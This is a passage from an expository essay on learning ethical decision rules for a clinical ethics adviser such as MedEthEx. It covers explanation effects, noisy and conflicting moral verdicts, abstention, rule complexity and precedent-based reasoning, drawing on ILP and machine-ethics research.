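Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that a correct learned rule can do harm. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands and resources so players would not recognise it. An ILP system learned how to win in one, two or three moves. For the main comparison, they randomly divided 58 people with average scores on a first test into two groups of 29. Both groups practised on nine positions and saw the correct moves. One group also saw explanations in words and pictures based on the learned rules.

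On a second test, the explanations made no difference to wins in one move. The group with explanations did better on wins in two moves (p = 0.028) but worse on wins in three (p = 0.005). The evidence for harm is stronger, since the benefit would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three kinds of position.

Ai and colleagues explain this with what they call a cognitive window. A rule helps people only if it is simple enough to take in and applying it is easier than solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in three moves had seven clauses. The researchers estimated from people's written descriptions of their strategies that the general public could take in about two clauses and a small group of students about four.

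MedEthEx's principle has four clauses, so it may already be near the limit. The comparison with the game rule is rough, because a player has to work through that rule's clauses in sequence, while a nurse needs only the clause that applies to her patient. Teaching clinicians one clause at a time might also help. A follow-up, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022), found that people understood some tasks better if they learned simpler ones first.

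#### Catching a model's mistakes

Understanding a rule is useful to a nurse mainly if it helps her notice when the rule is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether understanding a model helps people notice its mistakes, in four experiments with 3,800 people who estimated apartment prices with a statistical model's help. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and people saw either how it calculated its prediction or only the prediction.

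In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But they followed its advice on ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model greatly overpriced it. People who could see the model's workings corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 people had the same result.

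The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and in the fourth among people who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the details of the model had distracted people from the details of the apartment.

The participants were members of the public using linear regression, so the results may not hold for clinicians using rules or trees. They still suggest that, as a precaution, a nurse using an ethics adviser should record her own view of the case before she sees the recommendation. Warnings would help less, because a program can warn about an unusual combination of scores but cannot detect an unusual fact that the scores omit.

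Hildt reports that there is little empirical data on the effects of explanations in medical AI. She describes a randomised trial of a Danish neural network that analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests, without explaining its alerts. The network missed fewer cases than the dispatchers, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cases than those who worked alone. Hildt thinks the lack of explanations may have contributed, along with poor training and false alarms, but nobody has studied the reasons.

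### Faults outside the rule

The refusal principle doesn't mention religion, just as the bank's algorithm never received the applicants' race, but religion can still affect how a scorer rates a case. If she treats only unfamiliar beliefs as irrational fears, the worker will more often challenge refusals by patients from minority faiths. The rule is identical for everyone, so reading it would not expose the unfairness. An auditor would have to test the scoring, for example by giving several scorers the same story with only the religion changed.

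An auditor also cannot judge the choice of training cases from the rule alone. The auditor can trace the rule back to the four stories, but this does not reveal which stories are missing, and someone has to think of the baby in the caesarean case. Nor does a readable rule have to be the only one that fits. Two other monotone rules fit the same four verdicts and would have looked just as reasonable.

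Larger rules are harder for people to audit by reading. Ai and colleagues describe early work in which ID3 learned decision trees for chess endgames from carefully chosen board features. The trees were so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them. A computer can still check such a tree for contradictions or list the effects of an edit, but a person can no longer judge whether the whole rule makes sense.

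### Legal duties of explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. This requirement mainly applies to decisions made without real human involvement, so it probably does not cover an advisory system whose recommendation a nurse considers and may reject.

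The EU AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly, and design them so that people can oversee and override them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

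For most of the listed uses, the Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the system's output significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The clause and the scores would supply much of the explanation for the refusal principle, but a patient would probably also want to know why somebody judged his refusal less than fully autonomous.

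Whether the Act would cover an ethics adviser depends on the adviser's purpose. The Act's listed uses include deciding who is eligible for public healthcare and prioritising emergency patients, but not advising on a patient's refusal. But software that informs treatment decisions can count as a medical device, and the Act as adopted in 2024 treats AI medical devices as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them. An adviser that hospitals used for individual patients could therefore be covered as a medical device. This would not automatically bring a right to an explanation, because the Act grants that right only for the listed uses.

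## What happens when the judgements are unclear

One of the claims by Meier and colleagues is that symbolic learners struggle when data are not clear-cut. Data can be unclear in at least five ways:

- A wrong label: the ethicists agree that the worker should try again with the cancer patient, but someone enters "accept".
- A graded verdict: the ethicists think trying again is only slightly better, and the learner has no way to record "slightly".
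- A vague term: a patient in moderate pain is a borderline case of a fully autonomous refusal, and no further fact about him would settle it.
- Missing information: nobody knows whether the patient's family is pressuring him, but the nurse could find out.
- Disagreement among judges: two ethicists know the same facts about the cancer patient and give opposite verdicts.

A wrong label is hard to notice in a very small training set. In the refusal dilemma, none of the four training verdicts can be inferred from the other three, so reversing any one of them still leaves at least one monotone rule that fits all four. For example, if the virus case is mislabelled "try again", the learner could conclude that the worker should accept fully autonomous refusals and challenge all others. That rule is simpler than the correct one and fits all the training data.

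### Two opposite verdicts on one case

Suppose the training set gains a fifth case with the same scores as the cancer case but the verdict "accept". The cancer case makes the differentials (2, 2, −2) a positive example, and the new case makes them a negative one. Any clause that covers one also covers the other, so no rule can be both complete and consistent.

MedEthEx's procedure cannot exclude the copied case without also excluding the original case. As published, it would keep starting new clauses to cover the original case and never finish. The first version of Popper would reject every hypothesis and return no rule. GenEth would prompt the ethicist to change a verdict or add a feature, but adding a feature helps only if she can name a difference between the two patients.

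A tree learner still produces a tree. With yes-or-no questions, autonomy and severe harm again tie for first place, at 0.171 bits. If the learner picks autonomy, the next best question is about a significant lost benefit, and the result is:

```
Is the refusal fully autonomous?
  yes: accept
  no:  Would the patient lose a significant benefit?
         yes: try again
         no:  Would accepting it lead to any harm?
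                yes: tie (one "accept", one "try again")
                no:  accept
```

The tied leaf covers four of the 18 possible cases, including two in which the harm would be severe. If the program has to give an answer, it can break the tie by using the more common verdict in the group before the last question. That group contains the virus case, the cancer case and its copy, so the program would accept the refusal in all four cases. MedEthEx's original principle instead gives "try again" in all four.

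### Counting errors against rule length

A learner can handle contradictory examples if it is allowed to misclassify some of them, with a penalty for each error. The minimum description length principle sets this penalty by treating learning as compression. The best rule is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the rule and its errors. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) applies this principle in a version of Popper called Noisy Popper. On data with errors, Noisy Popper typically generalised better than the original. On clean data, it did equally well but was slower.

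MaxSynth, a later system in the same line, makes the trade-off explicit. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, give its cost function:

```
cost = literals in the rule + false positives + false negatives
```

A literal is a single condition or conclusion. A false positive is a negative example that the rule covers, and a false negative is a positive example that it misses.

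As a simplification, suppose the learner minimises a total that counts 1 for each condition in a clause and 1 for each misjudged example, and ignores conclusions. MedEthEx's clause for the virus case has three conditions. Dropping it subtracts 3 from the total and adds 1 for the resulting error, so the learner drops it and treats the virus verdict as noise. The program would then have no recommendation for the virus patient, or for a patient who refuses a treatment that would make no difference to him.

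At this price, the learner has no reason to keep the other clauses either:

| Rule | Conditions | Errors | Cost if an error costs 1 | If it costs 3 | If it costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clauses at all | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| MedEthEx without the virus clause | 5 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| MedEthEx's full principle | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With four examples and a penalty of 1 per error, no rule made of lower bounds has a lower total penalty than having no rule. The full principle has the lowest total penalty only if the penalty per error is more than 3.

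A penalty of 1 makes more sense in a large dataset, where a three-condition clause is worth adding once it corrects four cases. But the learner then keeps an exception only if it is common enough, however morally important it is. Suppose a hospital's training set contains a single refusal that endangers someone other than the patient. If the learner needs three conditions to describe that case, it will ignore it, even if the verdict is correct and the danger serious.

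*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that data are noisy only relative to a model, and that nobody can rule out a different model under which the same data are not noisy. If a feature for danger to other people were added, the exception might need only one condition, and the learner would then be less likely to ignore it. A case that is called noise may therefore just be one that the features describe badly.

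The disputed cancer case shows a further problem. Suppose an error costs 10. Whichever verdict the learner follows, it makes two errors, one false positive and one false negative. Following the original verdict takes MedEthEx's eight conditions, for a total of 28. Following the copy takes only five conditions, for a total of 25:

```
Δautonomy ≥ 3
Δbeneficence ≥ -3  and  Δautonomy ≥ -1
Δbeneficence ≥  3  and  Δautonomy ≥ -2
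```

The learner chooses the rule that fits the copy because it is shorter. This rule no longer includes nonmaleficence. Under it, the worker should accept any refusal, however severe the harm, unless the refusal is not fully autonomous and the patient would lose a significant benefit. No judge gave that verdict for severe harm. The copy only supports accepting a refusal that would lead to some harm.

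### Setting a penalty for each example

ILASP lets users give each example its own price. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, define the score that the program minimises:

```
score = length of the rule + penalties of all uncovered examples
```

Every solution must cover any example with an infinite penalty. Ethicists could give infinite penalties to the four agreed verdicts and a finite one to the disputed copy, and the learner would then keep the virus exception however long it is. Two opposite verdicts on the same case can't both have infinite penalties, because no solution could cover both.

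The same example can also appear several times, and a rule that gets it wrong is penalised for each copy. If three ethicists say "try again" and two say "accept", someone can enter all five verdicts instead of only the majority's, so the data show how close the vote was.

An experiment by Law and colleagues shows why individual penalties matter. ILASP had to use annotated video to learn when two people start or stop meeting. Of 24,530 pairs of consecutive moments, only 22 contained a change. With a penalty of 1 for every example, they expected ILASP to treat the 22 as noise and learn nothing, so they set the penalty for those 22 at 100. ILASP then had an F1 score of 0.842, compared with 0.792 for OLED, a system designed for this kind of task.

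The researchers could do this because they already knew which examples were important. For moral cases, somebody would have to decide which rare verdicts to protect, which is itself an ethical judgement. *The ILASP system for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020) mentions a newer system that lets users write their own scoring function, but those users would face the same decision.

Penalties work best with plenty of data. In a test on artificial graphs, Law and colleagues mislabelled up to 20% of the examples, and ILASP still averaged well above 90% accuracy. But it needed more examples as the noise increased. With few examples, it was more likely to fit the errors or ignore correct labels. Tolerating errors requires several examples that support the same point, but the four cases of the refusal dilemma are efficient because they barely overlap.

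ILASP can also learn from people who contradict themselves. In a dataset on car preferences, 60 people compared every pair of ten cars, and some gave answers that no consistent ranking could fit. ILASP learned weak constraints, which rank the options instead of excluding some of them, and correctly predicted 88% of the comparisons left out of training. In earlier work on the same data, decision trees scored 75% and Aleph, an older ILP system, scored 73%. Many of the omitted answers could be inferred from others in the training set, so Law and colleagues also tested ILASP after leaving out every comparison involving one car. Its accuracy was still 86%. Weak constraints can represent graded preferences between actions, although tastes in cars are a much simpler subject than treatment refusals.

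### The evidence behind the claim

Meier and colleagues support their claim about unclear data by citing *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017; journal version 2018). Evans and Grefenstette do write that traditional ILP systems cannot learn the intended rule if any example has the wrong label. This limitation follows from the requirement that a rule be complete and consistent, and it applies to MedEthEx's procedure.

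"Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data" introduces differentiable ILP (∂ILP), an ILP system that tolerates errors. It generates candidate clauses from a template and gives each one a weight. Statements have values between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. The program calculates its conclusions from the weighted clauses, measures how far they are from the labels, and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. A wrong label increases the loss but doesn't make the task impossible.

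The disputed cancer case would push ∂ILP towards a value between the two verdicts. If p is the value the program assigns to "trying again is preferable", the loss on the case and its oppositely labelled copy is −log p − log(1 − p). This loss is lowest at p = 0.5, which corresponds to the tied leaf of the tree.

Evans and Grefenstette tested ∂ILP on six artificial tasks after swapping the labels on a proportion of the positive and negative examples. The table gives the mean squared error on test data, where 0 is perfect.

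| Task | 10% mislabelled | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor of a number | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.425 |
| Less than | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| Member of a list | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| Son | 0.065 | 0.171 | 0.400 |
| Connected points in a graph | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.250 |
| Undirected edge in a graph | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.032 |

The paper's text reports perfect answers on five tasks at 10% noise, but its figures show only four. The test also included no older ILP system, so it doesn't measure how badly such systems cope with wrong labels. The paper's survey of related work describes one, nFOIL, that had already learned clauses from noisy data in 2005.

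Law and colleagues set out to refute the claim that ILP cannot handle noise. They ran ILASP on five of the six datasets, and on most of these, even with up to 40% of the labels wrong, its results were similar to ∂ILP's. *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* reports that many ILP systems handle noise by giving each example a penalty.

Meier and colleagues' claim about ILP is therefore too broad, and it was already out of date when they published it in 2022. It is still a fair criticism of the strict method that MedEthEx used, and none of these experiments involved moral judgements.

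∂ILP also has drawbacks. On clean data, its success depended on its random starting weights, and it solved one of the 20 tasks in only 10% of runs. It also needs so much memory that Evans and Grefenstette limited it to relations between at most two things. If the final weights are spread over several clauses, a reader no longer has one clear rule to inspect.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

Sharma and colleagues compared MaxSynth's cost function with a Bayesian one called minimum message length. It measures the length, in bits, of the shortest message that can communicate the rule and then the examples, given the rule. Unlike MaxSynth's function, it uses prior probabilities, which favour more general conditions, and it penalises rules that cover far more than the examples seen.

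They added noise to 30 datasets by picking between 10% and 50% of the training examples and relabelling them at random. In a balanced dataset, about half of the relabelled examples would keep their correct label, so 50% noise means that about a quarter of the labels are wrong. The two cost functions did not differ significantly in accuracy at any noise level. The Bayesian function did better on small training sets, and its advantage was largest, at 6.8 percentage points, with a single training example.

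That result is encouraging for subjects with few cases, but it concerns how rules are scored, not how they are found. In most of the tests, each function just picked the best of 10,000 random programs. Users also have to state in advance how many errors they expect.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) applies ILASP to unreliable observations. The system learns the sequence of steps in a task from sensors that sometimes report the wrong event, and it prioritises fitting the least uncertain histories. It performed about as well as systems with handwritten task descriptions. An ethics learner could similarly set a lower penalty for failing to fit a case with doubtful scores, such as the antibiotic case if the scorers disagree about whether the refusal is fully autonomous.

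*ANDRE* (2026) continues the differentiable approach. It learns how strongly to include, negate or leave out each possible condition, and needs no rule templates. Its developers describe it as strongly robust to wrong labels.

### Vague terms and fuzzy trees

With noise-tolerant learners, someone must still decide whether a borderline refusal is fully autonomous. Fuzzy logic lets the scorer answer "partly", because a case can belong to a category to any degree between 0 and 1.

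A decision tree can use these degrees directly. *Decision discovery using clinical decision support system decision log data* (Berkhout, Smit and Versendaal, 2024) starts with thresholds chosen by Quinlan's method and widens each one into a transition zone. A body temperature inside the zone counts as partly normal and partly high. The paper demonstrates the method on artificial data about whether a patient needs a catheter.

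*Assisting clinical diagnosis with interpretable fuzzy probabilistic modelling* (Capitoli, Nobile and colleagues, 2025) combines fuzzy categories with probabilities and applies the method to thyroid nodules and chronic kidney disease. Medical experts choose the questions and their order, and the probability of each outcome comes from the data. The program follows every branch that partly applies, multiplies the branch's probability by the degree to which it applies, and produces a probability for each of two diagnoses.

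In the refusal dilemma, suppose a patient's refusal is fully autonomous to degree 0.6, and accepting it would count as harmful to degree 0.5, with no significant benefit lost. In the correct tree, the weights are:

```
accept:     0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8
try again:  0.4 × 0.5       = 0.2
```

The nurse can see that the case is not clear-cut, which a plain "accept" would hide. But the numbers don't show why it is unclear. Suppose the patient is either free or under pressure from his family, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that he is free. She would get the same result. She should then ask him about his family, whereas more questions may not help with a patient who is simply in moderate pain.

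The probabilities are also unreliable when they are based on few cases. If the learner builds the correct tree from the four training cases, each leaf contains one case, so each verdict appears to have a probability of 100%.

### Verdicts that change when people repeat them

The same judge can also give different answers to the same case. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The first study had 30 participants and the second had 82. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs were shown repeatedly, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled.

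The researchers measured how often each person chose the patient they chose more often overall. In the second study, the rate was 99.0% to 99.6% for three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, but only 85.8% to 87.9% for three controversial pairs. Across both studies, people changed their answers to controversial pairs about 10% to 18% of the time. They were less consistent on pairs they found difficult.

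Few of these changes seem to have been slips. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Statistical models trained on the same person's answers, each from a different session, also made significantly different predictions, so the inconsistency affects learned rules as well as single verdicts.

This could matter a great deal for a learner with four training cases. If all four were controversial and each answer matched the judge's usual verdict 87% of the time, all four would match in only about 57% of sessions (0.87⁴), assuming the answers vary independently. Asking for each verdict on three occasions and using the most common answer would raise the figure to about 83%. The participants were members of the public, and ethicists may be more consistent. Anderson and colleagues also chose cases on which they expected ethicists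 to agree, and verdicts on such cases are unlikely to change.

When someone judges the same case differently a second time, the difference may be noise or a considered change of mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies this question using pairs of kidney patients described by eight features. Participants judged six of the pairs twice within each session and again in later sessions. This helps separate the two explanations, since a reversal within minutes looks more like noise, while a lasting shift between sessions looks more like a new opinion. Averaging all the answers would mix a judge's old opinion with the new one.

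### Letting the system abstain

Sometimes the program should make no recommendation and leave the decision to an ethics committee. The disputed cancer case shows how this could work. The six monotone rules that fit the other three verdicts agree on 14 of the 18 possible cases. The four on which they disagree are exactly the cases in the tied leaf, so the program could refer those to the committee without estimating probabilities.

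If reliable probabilities are available, the program can compare the cost of a referral with the cost of a mistake. Suppose that wrongly accepting a refusal costs 10, wrongly trying again costs 1 and a referral costs 0.4. If q is the probability that trying again is right, the expected costs are:

```
accept:     10 × q
try again:  1 − q
refer:      0.4
```

The program should accept if q is below 0.04, try again if q is above 0.6, and otherwise refer the case to the committee, as it would for a tie (q = 0.5). Capitoli and colleagues let users move the cut-off between their two diagnoses, but abstaining requires two cut-offs, because a single one always produces one diagnosis or the other.

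While the committee considers a referred case, the patient goes untreated. If the harm is severe and imminent, the hospital needs an interim rule that the ethicists agree on. The program can also only refer a disputed case if it has a record of the dispute. If three of five ethicists say "try again" and the training set contains only the majority verdict, the program will recommend trying again as firmly as if all five had agreed.

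## What happens when many factors interact

A rule about twenty factors may need only one clause or almost 185,000, depending on how the factors combine. Meier and colleagues claim that the factors in medical cases interact in such complex ways that accounting for all of them would take "a very long list of convoluted rules". This is true of only some combinations.

### When rules multiply

Severe pain, strong medication, pressure from relatives, lack of money and a misunderstanding about the treatment are five signs that a patient's refusal may not be fully autonomous. If a misunderstanding is decisive, one clause covers it. The learner needs five clauses with one condition each if any one of the signs is enough, and one clause with five conditions if all five have to be present.

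Suppose ethicists think a refusal is impaired when at least three of the five signs are present. There are ten ways to pick three signs from five, and each needs its own clause. For example, one patient has only pain, medication and pressure, and another has only pain, medication and lack of money. A clause that covers both patients cannot require pressure or lack of money, so it also covers a patient with just pain and medication, who has one sign too few.

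To check whether at least three of five signs are present, a decision tree can stop once it has found three that are present or three that are absent. The smallest such tree has 20 leaves. In general, a rule of the form "at least k of n signs" takes C(n, k) clauses or a tree with C(n + 1, k) leaves, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

| Rule | Clauses | Leaves in the smallest tree |
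|---|---|---|
| One particular reason decides | 1 | 2 |
| All 20 reasons must be present | 1 | 21 |
| Any one of 20 reasons is enough | 20 | 21 |
| At least 3 of 5 reasons | 10 | 20 |
| At least 10 of 20 reasons | 184,756 | 352,716 |

A learner with few examples also could not learn the last rule. MedEthEx starts a new clause only for a positive example that no existing clause covers, so it would need at least 184,756 training cases.

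A rule that ranks factors in a strict order of priority stays short because each factor takes one clause, so 20 factors need only 20 clauses. Boerstler and colleagues used such a rule as an artificial baseline in their research on kidney allocation. It gives the kidney to the patient with more dependents, and breaks ties by choosing the patient with less alcohol history, then less criminal history, then more years of life to gain.

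A weighted sum expresses any rule in the table in one line. For "at least 3 of 5", it gives each sign one point and compares the total with 3. Answer set programming can also count:

```
impaired(P) :- refuses(P), #count { S : sign(P, S) } >= 3.
```

This line means that a refusal is impaired if the patient has at least three different signs. The ten clauses are needed only if the rule language has no way to express counting. But a learner can find this shorter rule only if its users have allowed counting in the rules it considers.

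### Weighted sums and the missing constant

As the earlier calculation showed, no weighted sum of the three duty differentials with fixed weights fits the four training cases. Anderson and colleagues claim more broadly that linear weights are not expressive enough, but they cite their own 2005 paper instead of giving a proof. A weighted sum can fit the four cases if it includes a constant in favour of one action. The following proof of this is new.

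Let n, b and a again be the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, and let c be the constant. The differentials here are always the score for accepting minus the score for trying again, and the program accepts the refusal if the weighted sum plus c is above zero. The four verdicts then require:

```
Antibiotic (accept):        3a + c > 4n + 4b
Virus (accept):             2a + c > 2b
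Cancer (try again):         2a + c < 2n + 2b
Facial growth (try again):  2a + c < 4b
```

Doubling the cancer condition gives 4a + 2c < 4n + 4b. Combining this with the antibiotic condition gives 4a + 2c < 3a + c, so c must be below −a. The virus and facial growth conditions together imply 2b < 4b, so b is positive. This makes 2a + c positive, so c must be above −2a. The constant c must therefore lie between −2a and −a, which is possible only if a is positive. Zero is outside that range, so weights alone cannot satisfy all the conditions.

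One solution is n = 2, b = 1, a = 10 and c = −17, which gives the right verdict in all 18 cases. The negative constant favours trying again, and is needed because trying again always scores −1 on autonomy, so even an impaired refusal has an autonomy differential of 2 in favour of accepting. Once the constant is added, autonomy contributes 3 points towards accepting an impaired refusal and 13 towards accepting a fully autonomous one.

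Anderson and colleagues are therefore right about weights alone, but their objection does not apply to a weighted sum that adds a bonus for trying again. MedEthEx could not have used such a sum, because its principle compares any two actions by their scores, and the scores don't identify which action is "try again". The bonus would also be meaningless in a dilemma without that option.

The weights also do not resolve the two cases that the training verdicts leave open, in which an impaired refusal would lead to some or severe harm but no lost benefit. With the other numbers unchanged, n = 2, n = 1 and n = 0.6 all fit the four training verdicts but give different answers in these cases. With n = 2, the worker should try again in both cases. With n = 1, she should try again only if the harm is severe, and with n = 0.6 she should accept both refusals.

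### Reasons that change sides

Suppose a patient's relatives agree with his refusal. If they have nothing to gain, their agreement is a reason to accept it, because they know him well and think the choice is in character, but if they stand to inherit from him, it may be a reason to talk to him again. A weighted sum that treats agreement and inheritance as separate features cannot represent this, with or without a constant, because agreement would need a positive weight when the relatives have nothing to gain and a negative one when they stand to inherit.

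Philosophers call the view that reasons behave like this holism about reasons, and Jonathan Dancy is its best-known defender. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, describe a range of positions. Extreme atomists hold that a reason has the same weight and favours the same side in every context. Extreme holists hold that a fact can be a reason for an action in one context and a reason against it, or no reason at all, in another.

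Rules are still possible under holism, but they have to mention the context. A tree can test whether the relatives are heirs before it tests whether they agree, and a logic program can have a separate clause for each situation. A weighted sum can also work if someone adds a third feature, "the relatives agree and are heirs", with a large negative weight. A particularist would reply that the list of relevant contexts never ends.

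Holism is more damaging to learning from few examples. If harm, lost benefit and autonomy each count in a fixed direction, only three rules fit the four training verdicts. If the learner cannot assume this about harm, 56 rules fit. Under some of them, the worker should challenge an impaired refusal that leads to some harm but accept one that leads to severe harm. If the learner instead drops the assumption about autonomy, three rules still fit. A designer could therefore ask ethicists only about the features whose direction affects the result.

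#### Learning without stated principles

One response is to use a neural network, whose internal units can combine features in ways nobody listed beforehand. In a 2006 study, the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained small networks to classify cases of killing and allowing someone to die as acceptable or unacceptable, without giving the networks any moral principles. He used them to explore Dancy's suggestion that people could learn moral classification in this way. Guarini argued that principles still seem to matter when people reconsider a case and change its classification.

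A network could succeed by learning a rule that nobody can read, so its success would not show that no rule exists. A hospital that used a network would also give up the main advantage of a symbolic learner.

#### Default weights and modifiers

Alcaraz and colleagues take a middle position. In their model, every reason has a default weight that other facts can change. An undercutter reduces the weight to zero, an attenuator lowers it and an amplifier raises it. An action is required if the reasons for it outweigh those against it, forbidden if the reasons against it are stronger, and optional if they balance.

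In the example of the relatives, their inheritance could be an undercutter that cancels the value of their agreement. The model's weights cannot be negative, so this would not turn the agreement into a reason to try again, and someone would have to add a separate reason for suspicion. That may be an advantage, because a reader can see both why the agreement no longer counts and why the worker should be worried.

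The system learns the weights with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the candidate weights that best reproduce the known verdicts. A conference abstract, also titled *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), reports accuracy of at least 95% under "reasonable circumstances" and at least 80% when the training data are only a small percentage of all possible cases. These tests presumably used artificial cases, because nobody has a correct verdict for every possible case of a real moral problem. They show that the algorithm can recover the weights when the cases work as the model assumes.

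### Priorities from precedent

The philosopher John Horty ranks reasons instead of weighing them. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), which applies his logic to artificial agents, describes a theory with three parts: a set of facts, a set of default rules of the form "if X, then Y", and an order of priority among the rules. For the refusal dilemma, three default rules are enough:

- If the patient refuses, accept.
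- If accepting would lead to any harm, try again.
- If the patient would lose a significant benefit, try again.

No fixed order of these rules gives the right verdict in both the antibiotic and the cancer case. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains that Horty also has a version in which reasons determine the order, so the order depends on context. The first rule has the highest priority if the refusal is fully autonomous and the lowest otherwise. With this condition, the three rules give the right verdict in all 18 cases.

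If nobody has ranked two conflicting rules, there can be more than one acceptable set of rules to act on. *Acting for the Right Reasons* adopts what Horty calls the disjunctive account, under which an agent is obliged to do only what all these sets support. The worker would have a duty to accept or try again, but no duty to do either one in particular.

#### One ruling at a time

Horty's work on law suggests taking priorities among reasons from earlier decisions. When a common-law judge decides for one side, the decision shows that the reasons she relied on outweigh the opposing reasons in that case. Later judges must not reverse that priority, but they may reach a different result if a new case differs in a relevant way.

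*Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) includes Ilaria Canavotto's summary of her work with Horty and Eric Pacuit on using this model in machine ethics. Their approach builds up a body of norms piece by piece from decisions that different people make in particular circumstances. They propose using it in a robot childminder. A University of Maryland seminar announcement, *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (2023), lists the childminder along with open questions and work in progress.

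In the refusal dilemma, a stated reason can settle cases that the verdicts alone leave open. If the four training verdicts count as precedents without reasons, they settle every case that is at least as strong for the same side. This gives the same 12 verdicts as monotonicity and leaves the same two cases open. If the ethicists explain that the prospect of some harm was enough by itself to justify trying again with the cancer patient, then harm outweighs an impaired refusal, which settles both open cases as "try again". If they say they relied on harm and lost benefit together, both cases stay open.

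MedEthEx reaches "try again" in those cases because it prefers clauses with few conditions. Asking the ethicists for their reason would take one extra question, but the verdicts would then be based on a moral judgement rather than on this preference.

Precedents do not shorten a rule like "at least 10 of 20 reasons". A case with exactly ten reasons is no stronger than another case with a different ten, so each combination needs its own ruling. With precedents, though, people have to rule only on the combinations that actually occur.

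Precedents can also conflict, as when two ethicists give opposite verdicts on the cancer patient. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto examines a version of the model that does not require earlier decisions to be consistent. She argues that it still behaves sensibly, whereas MedEthEx's procedure would fail on conflicting verdicts like these.

The approach may eventually draw on written rules too. Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Mateis lead a project called AXAIS. According to the Vienna science fund WWTF, it combines language processing, logic and legal reasoning to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use.

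### Intermediate concepts

"Not fully autonomous" summarizes other facts, such as pain, pressure and misunderstanding. Intermediate concepts like this one, which stand between the basic facts and the verdict, can make a rule much shorter. Suppose ten facts can impair a refusal, six kinds of loss can justify concern, and the worker should try again if at least one of each is present. Without intermediate concepts, the rule needs 10 × 6 = 60 clauses. With them, it needs 17: ten to define "impaired", six to define "serious loss" and one to combine the two.

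Experts can supply intermediate concepts. METHAD, the advisory program by Meier and colleagues, has separate nodes for autonomy, beneficence and nonmaleficence between its inputs and its recommendation. Some ILP systems can also invent intermediate concepts, such as one equivalent to "parent" when learning to define "grandparent".

Invented concepts can shorten even the longest rule in the table. A program could work through the 20 reasons in order and keep a running count, with a concept for each stage, such as "at least four of the first nine reasons are present". The rule "at least 10 of 20" then needs 210 clauses of at most two conditions each. But it would also need 109 intermediate concepts with no moral meaning, so an ethicist would learn little from reading it, even though each clause is short.

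Even a familiar concept can cover cases that differ in important ways. A patient who wrongly believes he no longer has cancer and a patient whose relatives gently press him to refuse treatment may both count as "not fully autonomous". A learner that uses this concept will apply the ruling on the first patient to the second if the stakes are the same, while a learner that uses only the basic facts will not, because one patient has a false belief and the other is under pressure.

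Researchers in AI and law disagree about whether intermediate factors should help determine which precedents are binding. Trevor Bench-Capon argues that they should not, while Canavotto and Horty defend a role for them in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*. *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (2025) says Bench-Capon's main objection is that different facts may establish the same intermediate factor with different strengths. It replies that a version of the model with degrees avoids his criticisms.

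For the refusal dilemma, this means replacing "not fully autonomous" with several levels of impairment. A ruling about a serious delusion would then apply to refusals that are equally or more impaired, but not automatically to a refusal made under gentle pressure. Using four levels of autonomy instead of two would double the number of possible cases from 18 to 36, and the ethicists would probably need to judge more of them.

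### How people combine factors in kidney allocation

How complicated a learned rule has to be depends partly on how people combine many factors. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public in 2024 about who should receive an available kidney. Each participant discussed which facts about patients were relevant, then chose between two patients in each of three comparisons. The patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained, number of dependents, time on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

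Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or transformed a feature in some other non-linear way. Three of them cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Four thought waiting time mattered only between about five and ten years, after the researchers told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

Some participants also described interactions. Two thought that child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were similar in other ways.

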